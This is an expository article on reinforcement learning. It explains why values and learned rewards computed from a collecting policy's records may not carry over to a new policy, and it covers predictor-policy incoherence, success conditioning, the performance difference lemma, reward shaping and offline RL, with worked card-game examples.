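# How learned rewards can depend on the policy that collected the data

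## Policies, values and rewards learned from data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback, called reward. Examples include a robot that earns a point for each can it collects and a chatbot trained on human ratings. Such a system can gather its own experience, but developers often already have records of another decision-maker's actions, such as a hospital's treatment histories, games between people, or answers from an earlier version of the same chatbot. Developers commonly use these records to score each action by what followed it. What followed depended partly on what the decision-maker did next, so the score reflects that decision-maker's habits as well as the merit of the action. The score may therefore be wrong for a system that would act differently afterwards.

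### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), reduces it to three signals that pass between a decision-maker and its surroundings. The state s is the information available when the decision-maker chooses, the action a is the choice, and the reward r is a single number that arrives afterwards. In one example, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery goes flat and a person has to rescue it.

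An episode is one complete run of such a process, from a starting state to an end, like a single game of chess. It is a sequence s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on, where the subscript is the step t. The continuation of an action is everything that happens after it until the episode ends.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s) = P(aₜ = a | sₜ = s)

At low charge, the robot's policy might be to recharge 70% of the time and search 30% of the time. The collecting policy, written β, produced the recorded data and is often called the "behaviour policy" or "logging policy". The new policy, written π, is the one to be evaluated or trained with those data, and is usually called the "target policy" or "evaluation policy".

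The probability of an entire episode shows where the policy enters. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a product, which without the reward terms is:

P(episode) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Half of these factors describe the environment and would be the same for any policy. The other half depend on the policy, with one factor for each choice in the episode. Records collected with β therefore come from the right environment, but how often each possible history appears in them depends on how likely β is to produce it.

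The return is the total reward from some step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. With γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which slightly favours reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In tasks of known, finite length, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

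Returns are easiest to compute backwards, because Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. For example, an exercise in Sutton and Barto uses the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3, 2 with γ = 0.5. The last return is 2, the one before it is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the earlier ones, still going backwards, are 8, 6 and 2. The first action has a positive return despite its reward of −1 because the later rewards outweigh that loss.

### Action values, state values and advantages

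A return describes one episode. A value is an expected return, the average over all the ways an episode might go if a named policy makes the choices. The state value is the expected return from a state when π acts from there on:

V^π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action value is the expected return after one particular action, which π itself might rarely choose, when π makes every later choice:

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

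The advantage is the difference between the two, and measures how much better an action is than π's average choice in that state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose a state offers two actions, with action values 0.8 and 0.4, and π picks each half the time. The state value is the average of these under π, 0.6, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If π shifts to picking the better action 90% of the time, and nothing changes in later steps, the state value rises to 0.76. The better action's advantage then shrinks to +0.04, even though its action value is still 0.8.

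The superscript π is easy to overlook, and dropping it causes much of the trouble in this subject. Sutton and Barto explain that the rewards an agent can expect depend on the actions it will take, so a value only has meaning relative to a policy. Estimates of value are also relative to a policy. The simplest method averages the returns that followed every recorded visit to a state where the decision-maker took action a. As visits accumulate, that average approaches the action value of the policy that was acting. With β's records, it approaches Q^β, which may differ from Q^π, and collecting more of these records doesn't remove the difference.

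### Reward and value

A reward settles what counts as good at this step. A value is a forecast of what will follow if a named policy acts. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, compares rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgement of how well things are going. In a formula, the action value splits into one part of each kind:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The expected reward r depends on the environment and on the action. The second term depends on π as well.

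A small grid world from the same textbook gives a numerical example. An agent moves about a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it tries to step off the edge. Any move from one special square, A, earns 10 points and takes the agent to a square on the bottom row. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that picks among the four directions at random, that landing square has a value of −1.3, because an agent moving at random from there often bumps into the edge. The value of A is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. Under a policy that never tries to step off the edge, the agent never loses a point, so the value of A is at least 10, even though the reward at A is the same under both policies.

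*Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook (Bista, 2026), puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls. This mistake is easy to make when a learned score is used as a training signal. For example, a developer might fit a function f(s, a) to the returns that followed each action in β's records, so that f estimates Q^β, a value. The developer might then train a new policy π using f where the algorithm expects the reward r. The code would run without error, because rewards and values are both single numbers attached to a state and an action, but π would be trained to maximize a reward that is actually a prediction of β's returns.

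One consequence is double counting. Suppose solving a puzzle gives a reward of 1, and β has a 0.9 probability of solving it from any step along the way. The expected return is 0.9 whether the solution takes three steps or ten. But if the developer adds up f as though it were a reward, three steps total 2.7 and ten steps total 9, so the new policy learns to take unnecessary steps. Choosing the action with the highest f at each step, without adding the scores up, avoids this, but the choice still depends on β.

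Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might capture pieces and lose the game. Captures do predict wins in ordinary play, presumably because players who are ahead go on to use their advantage. A count of captured pieces is therefore a rough value estimate for ordinary players, but a poor reward for a program that may play differently. Sutton and Barto suggest putting knowledge about how to achieve the goal in the initial policy or the initial value estimates.

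### How language models learn from rewards

A language model fits the same scheme. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state as the old text with that token added. The model is the policy because it gives a probability to every possible next token. An episode is one complete answer.

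Training with human preferences usually begins with a model that already writes fluent text. Developers sample two or more answers to each of many prompts and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The model that wrote the rated answers is the collecting policy, and the model in training is the new policy, which moves a little further from the collecting policy with each update. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests.

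In either case, the reward often comes only once, after the last token, so it is unclear which of several thousand tokens were responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, treats it as the field's main bottleneck, which gets worse as episodes grow longer and more complex. The simplest method gives every token the same credit, so a sound early step is penalized along with a mistake near the end.

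Assigning credit more precisely requires judging the intermediate steps of an answer. One option is a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of reasoning. Another is to return to an intermediate step, have the model finish the answer several times from there, and compare the outcomes. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests two versions of this second approach, one that returns to a random step and one that returns to the point where the model judges that it went wrong. The latter did better on reasoning benchmarks, and it also beat a standard method with uniform credit. In both versions, the model being trained writes the continuations, so the comparison reflects its own policy, at least until further training changes it. If another model had written them, the same procedure would have measured how well that model recovers from each step.

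### Conditioning and intervening

So far we have assumed that the state contains everything that matters, but real records often leave something out. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influenced both the collector's action and the outcome. For example, a doctor may choose a milder treatment because a patient looks frail, but write down only the treatment and the result.

With a hidden confounder, seeing an action and setting it are different things: people carrying umbrellas are a sign of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not make it rain. To condition on an action is to look only at the cases where it occurred, and whatever usually causes the action comes along with it. To intervene, written do(a), is to set the action from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes. If u is the hidden variable and y the outcome, then:

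P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(u | a) P(y | a, u)

P(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | a, u)

The two lines differ only in how much weight each value of u gets. Suppose 40% of mornings are cloudy, it rains after 75% of cloudy mornings and never after clear ones, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of cloudy mornings and 10% of clear ones. Of the days when people carry umbrellas, 86% are cloudy and 64% are rainy. If somebody hands out umbrellas every day, it still rains on 30% of days.

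An action value is the expected return when the new policy intervenes by taking action a for its own reasons. An average over the records instead conditions on the collector, β, having chosen a. The two agree when the recorded state includes everything that both influenced β's choice and affects the outcome. Even then, β also made the later choices in the records, so the recorded returns depend on how β acted after a.

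### When a score carries over to another policy

All of this leads to one question. If someone computes a score from continuations that one policy produced, when is that score still right for another policy? It can go wrong in several separate ways:

- The collecting policy made the later choices and the new policy would make different ones, as in a three-round card game from Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, where random players usually waste the best opening card.
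- An analyst may try to correct for the difference between the policies with importance weights, which compare how probable each recorded choice is under the two, and the corrected estimate may still be biased or very noisy.
- A hidden confounder may have influenced both the collector's actions and the outcomes, so that an action looks better or worse than it is.
- A model that imitates the collector may treat an action it generated itself as evidence about facts that only the collector could see, an error known as an auto-suggestive delusion.
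- A reward model may have to score answers unlike any it was fitted on, because training has moved the new policy away from the one that wrote them.

These faults need different remedies, and more data of the same kind often doesn't fix them. Douglas and colleagues make this point about auto-suggestive delusions and about predictor-policy incoherence, their name for choosing an action as if the policies in the training data would make the later choices. A larger model or more of the same records fixes neither, because the model can predict its records perfectly and still choose badly. Data from the new policy's own behaviour can help. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) proves that retraining a model on its own actions reduces the incoherence and improves the return.

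## An action's value depends on who acts afterwards

Douglas and colleagues use the three cards game to show how a score can be right for the players in the records and wrong for a new player. A player takes three turns and lays down a diamond or a heart on each. Playing three diamonds always gives a reward of 1. Playing a heart on the first turn gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the player does on the other two turns. Every other sequence gives 0. The best plan is therefore to play three diamonds.

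Suppose the records come from players who toss a fair coin to choose each card. After a first diamond, these players need two more diamonds to win, and they play them with probability 1/2 × 1/2. The values under this collecting policy, β, are:

Q^β(first diamond) = 1/4

Q^β(first heart) = 1/2

V^β = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8

Opening with a diamond therefore has an advantage of −1/8, and opening with a heart has one of +1/8. A new policy trained on these scores would learn to open with a heart and would win half its games.

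Under the optimal policy, a first diamond is worth 1, because two more diamonds always follow it. A first heart is still worth 1/2, because nothing the player does afterwards affects the payoff. If a player instead plays a diamond with probability q on each later turn, a first diamond is worth q², so it is a better opening than a heart when q is above about 0.71.

### What a model learns from the winners

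Some methods don't compute values. A developer trains a model to predict the next move in recorded games, with each game marked as a win or a loss. The developer then sets the mark to "win" and lets the model play the moves it predicts, hoping it will play like a winner. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, works roughly like this.

Bayes' rule gives the opening that such a model learns from the coin-tossers:

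P(first diamond | win) = P(first diamond) × P(win | first diamond) / P(win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (3/8) = 1/3

Of 800 games, about 400 start with a diamond and 100 of those are won, while 400 start with a heart and 200 of those are won. Since 200 of the 300 won games started with a heart, the model opens with a heart two times out of three.

After a first diamond, however, the same model plays perfectly, because every winner who opened with a diamond went on to play two more. A first diamond is therefore worth 1 when the model plays the rest of the hand. But the model opens with one only a third of the time, as if a coin-tosser were going to play the remaining cards. It wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, more than the coin-tossers' 3/8 but less than the 1 it would get by always opening with a diamond.

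This is the predictor-policy incoherence that Douglas and colleagues describe. As Karwowski and Douglas explain it, the model chooses the action that leads to success if the players in the data make the later choices, but an agent needs the action that leads to success if the agent itself makes them.

To calculate the size of the error, suppose a policy chooses each opening in proportion to its probability of winning. If coin-tossers play the later cards, a diamond wins with probability 1/4 and a heart with probability 1/2, so the policy opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time. If the model plays them, a diamond always wins and a heart still wins half the time, so the policy opens with a diamond 2/3 of the time. A policy that matches its own later play is coherent, in Karwowski and Douglas's terms, but it isn't necessarily optimal. This one still opens with a heart 1/3 of the time, so it wins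 only 5/6 of its games.

### Why more data doesn't help

Nothing is wrong with the records in this example. They contain every card, all the players follow the same rule, and no hidden variable influences both the cards and the payoff. With unlimited games, the share of winners who opened with a diamond would still be 1/3, and a larger model would reproduce that share more exactly.

Adding some good players helps, but it may not be enough. If one player in ten is an expert who always plays three diamonds and the rest toss coins, a first diamond wins 39% of the time, still less often than a heart. The two openings win equally often only when a fifth of the players are experts. Douglas and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of this kind of mixture. When experts share an opening with many weak players, most players who choose it are weak, so a model correctly predicts a poor result.

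In the mixture of experts and coin-tossers, the player's identity is a hidden variable. Recording it would help, because the developer could then ask for an expert's move. But the incoherence also appears with coin-tossers alone, when there are no experts to ask for.

### Retraining on the model's own wins

The remedy is to change who plays the later cards in the data. The developer lets the model play, keeps the games it wins, trains it to imitate those games, and repeats. Douglas and colleagues write one round of this as a goal-conditioning operator, G, which turns a policy π into a new one:

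G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, win) = π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a) / V^π(s)

The second form follows from Bayes' rule, because the action value is the probability of winning when the payoff is 0 or 1. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of one action against another by the ratio of their action values.

In the first round, the coin-tossers supply the games and the ratio of diamond to heart is 1/4 to 1/2, so the odds of a first diamond fall by half. After that, the model supplies the games and always follows a first diamond with two more, so the ratio becomes 1 to 1/2 and the odds double every round.

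| Rounds | Probability of a first diamond | Odds | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin-tossers) | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 4 | 9/10 |

After nine rounds, the model opens with a diamond more than 99% of the time. A result from Karwowski and Douglas confirms these figures. When every action leads to a fixed next state, k rounds of retraining have the same effect as conditioning the original policy once, with each final probability of success raised to the power k. Here, a first diamond has a weight of 1/4 and a first heart has a weight of (1/2)^k, so the odds in favour of a diamond after k rounds are 2^(k−2) to 1.

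The first round makes the opening worse but the results much better, because all of the improvement comes from the second and third cards. If coin-tossers had kept playing those cards, the move towards hearts would have raised the share of wins from 3/8 to 5/12. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that, in general, one exact round never lowers the probability of success. It also shows that when a single choice changes and the old policy makes the rest, the gain as a fraction of the old value equals the variance of the action values divided by the square of their mean. For the opening card this is (1/8)² / (3/8)² = 1/9, which matches the rise from 3/8 to 5/12.

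### When retraining reaches the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action in every state a probability above zero (full support). The proof covers any problem with finitely many states, actions and steps and a win-or-lose reward at the end.

Their proof works backwards from the last choice. No choices remain after it, so each action's probability of winning is fixed, and k rounds give:

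π_k(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × P(win | s, a)^k

As k grows, the best actions replace the rest. Once the last choice has settled, the values at the choice before it settle too, so that choice settles in the same way, and so on back to the first.

Full support matters because retraining only reweights what the policy already does. If the collectors never played three diamonds, no number of rounds would produce that sequence. Even when the condition holds, progress can be slow. Suppose the collectors play diamonds on only 10% of turns, so that three diamonds turn up in one game in a thousand. The first round then cuts the probability of a first diamond from 10% to about 0.2%, and diamonds take ten rounds to become the more common opening. With just 1,000 recorded games, there is a 37% chance that none contains three diamonds, in which case a model that fitted the winners exactly would never open with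 a diamond. More data does help with this problem, because it makes three-diamond games more likely to appear in the records.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved convergence for the same update under an older name. Their main theorem assumes that all rewards are positive, and an appendix covers zero rewards. In finite problems, they find that the gap to the best value shrinks at least geometrically. Russo is more cautious about repeated rounds in practice, because the method has no built-in exploration and could stall if the policy settles too early on poor actions. The convergence theorems rule this out for exact updates from a policy with full support, but not for a model that learns from a limited sample of its own games.

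Retraining also keeps changing a policy after it becomes coherent. In the card game, the policy after three rounds opens with a diamond 2/3 of the time, the coherent figure calculated earlier, and the next round raises this to 4/5. Karwowski and Douglas saw a similar pattern in their simulations. With the standard of coherence held fixed, incoherence fell for some rounds and later rose, although their theorem guarantees that the return never falls. Over the first four rounds, the correlation between higher return and lower incoherence averaged 0.978 across 140 small random decision problems.

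### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues also tested the remedy on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the model, which had 2.68 million parameters, on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, including markers for who won. They then set the marker to a win for the model's side and had the model play an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own games, repeated this step once, and averaged the results over four runs of the full experiment. They also measured incoherence as the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the win marker.

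| | Before fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score moving first | 0.7125 | 0.8225 | 0.8325 |
| Score moving second | 0.615 | 0.6775 | 0.6825 |
| Incoherence moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Incoherence moving second | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |

The scores rose as the theory predicts, with most of the gain in the first round. They rose for the second player too, even though the model always moved first in the games used for fine-tuning. The measured incoherence fell and then went back up. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that incoherence vanishes in the limit, but it leaves the reason for the better scores unclear.

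Retraining on wins can improve a policy even when there are no later choices to mispredict. In an example from Russo, a player chooses once between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If the player starts with an even split, one round of conditioning on wins raises the chance of choosing the better machine to only 50.5%, so further rounds would keep helping. The tic-tac-toe data may leave similar room for improvement. A move that wins at once ends the game, so from a given position it appears in only one game on the list, while a move that lets play continue usually appears in many. The typical player in the data therefore often passes up an immediate win, and a model that imitates the winners would learn some of that habit. Fine-tuning could correct it without making the model better at anticipating its own later moves.

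Both experiments in the paper, this one and another with a padlock, use small models and synthetic games. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step. Karwowski and Douglas used test problems with at most 122 states and list sequence models as future work. They suggest training a sequence model on a game such as chess with a controlled dataset. Researchers could then compute the right answer to each of their two questions and see which answer the model's moves match.

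### Language models

No one seems to have directly measured incoherence in large language models yet. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may help explain why these models need careful prompts to perform well, but they don't test the idea.

The nearest evidence comes from models' estimates of how long their own work will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models for these estimates before they started each of 68 tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. Both often predicted the minutes a person might need for work that took them seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to guess too low. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that agents built on newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also mostly overestimated the time they needed. An agent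 that planned around human speeds would be making an error much like incoherence. But Garikaparthi offers a simpler explanation for the bad estimates, that a model can't observe its own speed, and neither study tested whether they lead to worse choices.

Common training methods already include the remedy. Developers often sample many answers from a model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. Russo shows that this is success conditioning applied to text. If the developer collects fresh answers after every small update, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Incoherence should therefore be most serious in a model that learned only from other people's text and then has to act as an agent. It should matter less after reinforcement learning, as long as the model sometimes tries plans that looked bad in its training data.

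Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* by training an agent to predict its next several actions at each step as well as the immediate one. They train it on its own successful attempts at tasks and collect new attempts at every iteration, so the later actions come from a recent version of the same agent. Their method beat standard reinforcement learning overall on three simulated environments and needed up to half as many samples on one of them, though it did worse on a set of airline customer-service tasks. They didn't measure incoherence, so the gains might just come from each attempt giving the agent more to learn from.

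Douglas and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately leaving incoherence in place to keep a powerful model from carrying out certain long plans. According to their results, this limit would weaken as soon as someone trained the model further on its own successes.

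## When a score based on the collector's behaviour still leads to the best policy

In the three cards game, the advantage calculated from the coin-tossers' records is −1/8 for a first diamond and +1/8 for a first heart. A player who takes the card with the higher score opens with a heart and gives up a certain win. But the second and third cards also have scores, and a player who maximises the total over the whole game chooses three diamonds.

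A coin-tosser wins with probability 1/4 after one diamond and 1/2 after two. A second diamond therefore has an advantage of 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4, and a third has an advantage of 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. After a first heart, no later card changes the chance of winning, so each later card has an advantage of 0.

| Cards played | Advantages under β | Sum | Chance of winning minus 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three diamonds | −1/8, +1/4, +1/2 | 5/8 | 1 − 3/8 |
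| Two diamonds, then a heart | −1/8, +1/4, −1/2 | −3/8 | 0 − 3/8 |
| A diamond, a heart, then either card | −1/8, −1/4, 0 | −3/8 | 0 − 3/8 |
| A heart, then any two cards | +1/8, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 − 3/8 |

In every row, the sum equals the chance of winning minus 3/8, the coin-tossers' average. Ranking the sequences by summed advantage therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how often they win, even though the coin-tossers play badly.

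### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works for any two policies. Their result, the performance difference lemma, is:

V^π(s₀) − V^β(s₀) = E_π[A^β(s₀, a₀) + γA^β(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^β(s₂, a₂) + …]

The advantages on the right belong to the collecting policy, but the average runs over episodes that the new policy produces.

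The proof needs only the definition of an advantage:

A^β(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γV^β(sₜ₊₁)] − V^β(sₜ)

In an episode of three steps with γ = 1, the advantages add up, on average, to:

(r₀ + V^β(s₁) − V^β(s₀)) + (r₁ + V^β(s₂) − V^β(s₁)) + (r₂ − V^β(s₂)) = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ − V^β(s₀)

Each intermediate state value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves the new policy's return minus the collector's value at the start. The terms cancel in the same way when γ is below 1, and *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) works through that case line by line for episodes that never end.

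V^β(s₀) does not depend on π, so a policy that maximizes the expected sum of β's advantages also maximizes its own return, however poor β was. This guarantee requires exact advantages for every action π might take, including those β rarely took, and it fails if a hidden confounder influenced the records.

### Potential-based shaping

The same cancellation explains an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Extra rewards can backfire. In one experiment from the 1990s, a program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in loops instead, because each loop earned it more of the extra reward.

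Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. An agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero, or the agent could profit by repeating it. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted extra rewards always total −Φ(s₀). This total doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy stays the best.

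Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment. Other changes to a reward can still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all of them.

Suppose a developer uses the collector's state value, V^β, as the potential. The shaped reward is then r + γV^β(s′) − V^β(s), and its average for a given state and action is the collector's advantage, A^β(s, a). Using this advantage as a reward is therefore a case of potential-based shaping. A bad collector gives a bad potential, which may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

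Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potential as its initial value estimates. If the collector's values are used as the potential, they act as a first guess that later experience can correct. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to reach a goal into the initial values, not the reward.

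### Choosing the highest score at each step

Many methods choose the action with the highest advantage in each state, which is called greedy choice, instead of adding up advantages over an episode. That action also has the highest Q^β, because the two scores differ only by V^β(s), which is the same for every action in a state.

Choosing actions greedily is one round of policy improvement, and the lemma shows why this never makes a policy worse when the values are exact. The collector's advantages average zero in each state under its own choices, so at least one action has an advantage of zero or more. A greedy policy always takes such an action, so every term in the lemma's sum is zero or more, and the sum can't be negative.

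In the card game, the greedy policy opens with a heart and raises the share of wins from 3/8 to 1/2. It would also play a diamond after a diamond, but it never opens with one. One round of retraining on wins does better in this game, raising the share to 2/3, because the retrained policy still opens with a diamond a third of the time.

A second round of greedy improvement finds the best plan. The developer computes new values for the greedy policy. This policy would follow a first diamond with two more, so a first diamond is now worth 1, while a first heart is still worth 1/2. The next greedy policy plays three diamonds and always wins. Alternating between evaluation and greedy improvement is called policy iteration.

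*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the greedy choice is the best possible change to a policy in a single state, as long as the policy stays the same everywhere else and never returns to that state. If coin-tossers were going to play the last two cards, a heart would be the right opening. But greedy improvement changes how the later cards are played at the same time, so the values it used to choose the opening are out of date.

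The number of rounds needed varies a lot between problems. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a bound in which each round multiplies the largest gap to the best value by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees only a 1% reduction per round, so halving the gap could take 69 rounds. In practice, policy iteration often finishes in far fewer rounds.

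Kakade and Langford describe a related problem, which they call a measure mismatch. One round of improvement maximizes the average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, but the lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits. Coin-tossers reach the second card after a diamond in half their games, and the third card after two diamonds in a quarter. With these weights, always playing diamonds scores −1/8 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the greedy policy scores 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8. But always playing diamonds truly gains 5/8 over the coin-tossers, and the greedy policy gains only 1/8, so weighting by the old policy's visits ranks the two in the wrong order.

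Kakade and Langford's algorithm starts episodes from a wider range of states and moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy at each update. Even in the card game, a partial update is better than a full one. A policy that makes the greedy choice 72% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin wins 53% of its games, because it sometimes opens with a diamond and then usually continues well.

### Changing the discount or adding up action values

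Summed advantages can also give the wrong answer if the developer changes the discount factor. The advantages in the card game assume γ = 1. Suppose a training algorithm takes them as rewards but discounts later ones by γ. Three diamonds then score:

−1/8 + γ/4 + γ²/2

A first heart still scores 1/8, because its later advantages are zero. The two totals are equal at γ = 1/2, and the heart's is higher for any smaller γ, down to γ = 0, which is greedy choice.

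The mismatch between the discounts causes this error, not discounting itself. If both payoffs arrive after the third card and the developer uses the same γ to compute the advantages and to add them up, three diamonds total 5γ²/8 and a first heart totals γ²/8, so the diamonds score higher for every γ above zero. With mismatched discounts, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the leftover terms favour actions that quickly reach states where the collector does well.

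Training algorithms commonly use a discount much closer to 1 than to 1/2, but even with γ = 0.99, a benefit that arrives 100 steps after a sacrifice counts for only 37% of its size. The choice of discount wouldn't matter if the scores were an optimal policy's exact advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that greedy choice is then already optimal, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less.

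Adding up action values is riskier than adding up advantages because it brings back the double counting described earlier. Three diamonds have action values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which total 1.75. A first heart and any two cards after it have action values of 1/2 each, which total 1.5. The diamonds score higher, but only because of the probabilities in this example. If a first heart won with probability 0.6, the total would be 1.8, and it would score higher than three diamonds even though three diamonds would still be certain to win.

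| How the developer uses β's scores | Three diamonds | First heart | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare advantages of the first card | −0.125 | 0.125 | Heart |
| Sum advantages, γ = 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | Diamonds |
| Sum the same advantages, γ = 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.125 | Heart |
| Sum action values | 1.75 | 1.5 | Diamonds |
| Sum action values, heart wins 60% | 1.75 | 1.8 | Heart |
| Sum advantages, heart wins 60%, γ = 1 | 0.575 | 0.175 | Diamonds |

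The two kinds of sum differ by the total of V^β over the states the new policy visits. An agent can raise that total by staying longer in states with high V^β, which is why the longer solution scored higher in the earlier puzzle example. With advantages, a step that leaves the probability of success at 0.9 scores 0 and the step that solves the puzzle scores 0.1, so the short and long solutions both total 0.1.

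### One-step offline reinforcement learning

Choosing greedily on the collector's values can miss the best policy, but some developers still stop after one round because later rounds need values for policies that didn't collect the data. In offline reinforcement learning, a developer has a fixed set of records and can't gather more. The developer can tell directly from those records how well the collector did, but the value of any other policy is harder to estimate.

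In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested how well a single round of evaluation and improvement works. Their one-step method estimates Q^β, then improves the policy once while keeping it close to β. They compared it with a multi-step version, which fully re-evaluates each new policy from the same records, and an iterative version, which alternates many small updates to the values and the policy. The tests came from D4RL, a standard set of offline problems that includes simulated half-cheetah, walker and hopper robots. On D4RL's scale, 100 is roughly expert performance.

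Averaged over the three robots, with the same method for keeping the policy close to β, their scores come to:

| Source of the records | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium and expert policies | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

One step did best when the collector was reasonably competent. With random records, further rounds helped, although every method scored poorly. When the researchers mixed random and medium-quality records, a surprisingly small share of medium-quality records was enough for one step to overtake the iterative method. However, they chose settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a hospital with only past records couldn't safely do.

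Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons for the failures of repeated improvement. As a policy moves away from the collector, fewer of the records resemble what it does, so its value estimates get worse. Errors also compound from round to round. If the estimates are too high for an action that the collector rarely took, the next policy takes that action more often, and the next evaluation passes the overestimate back to the states that lead there. Because the developer keeps reusing the same records, no new data corrects the error.

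More rounds should therefore help when the records cover many actions well and the collector made poor use of good opportunities. The coin-tossers meet both conditions. Their records contain every sequence of cards, so with enough games a developer can evaluate the greedy policy accurately and take the second step.

*You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) also reports competitive results on part of D4RL with a single evaluation. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) reports that single-step methods did very poorly on D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, which require an agent to combine parts of several poor routes into a good one. Methods that pass values back over many steps did much better.

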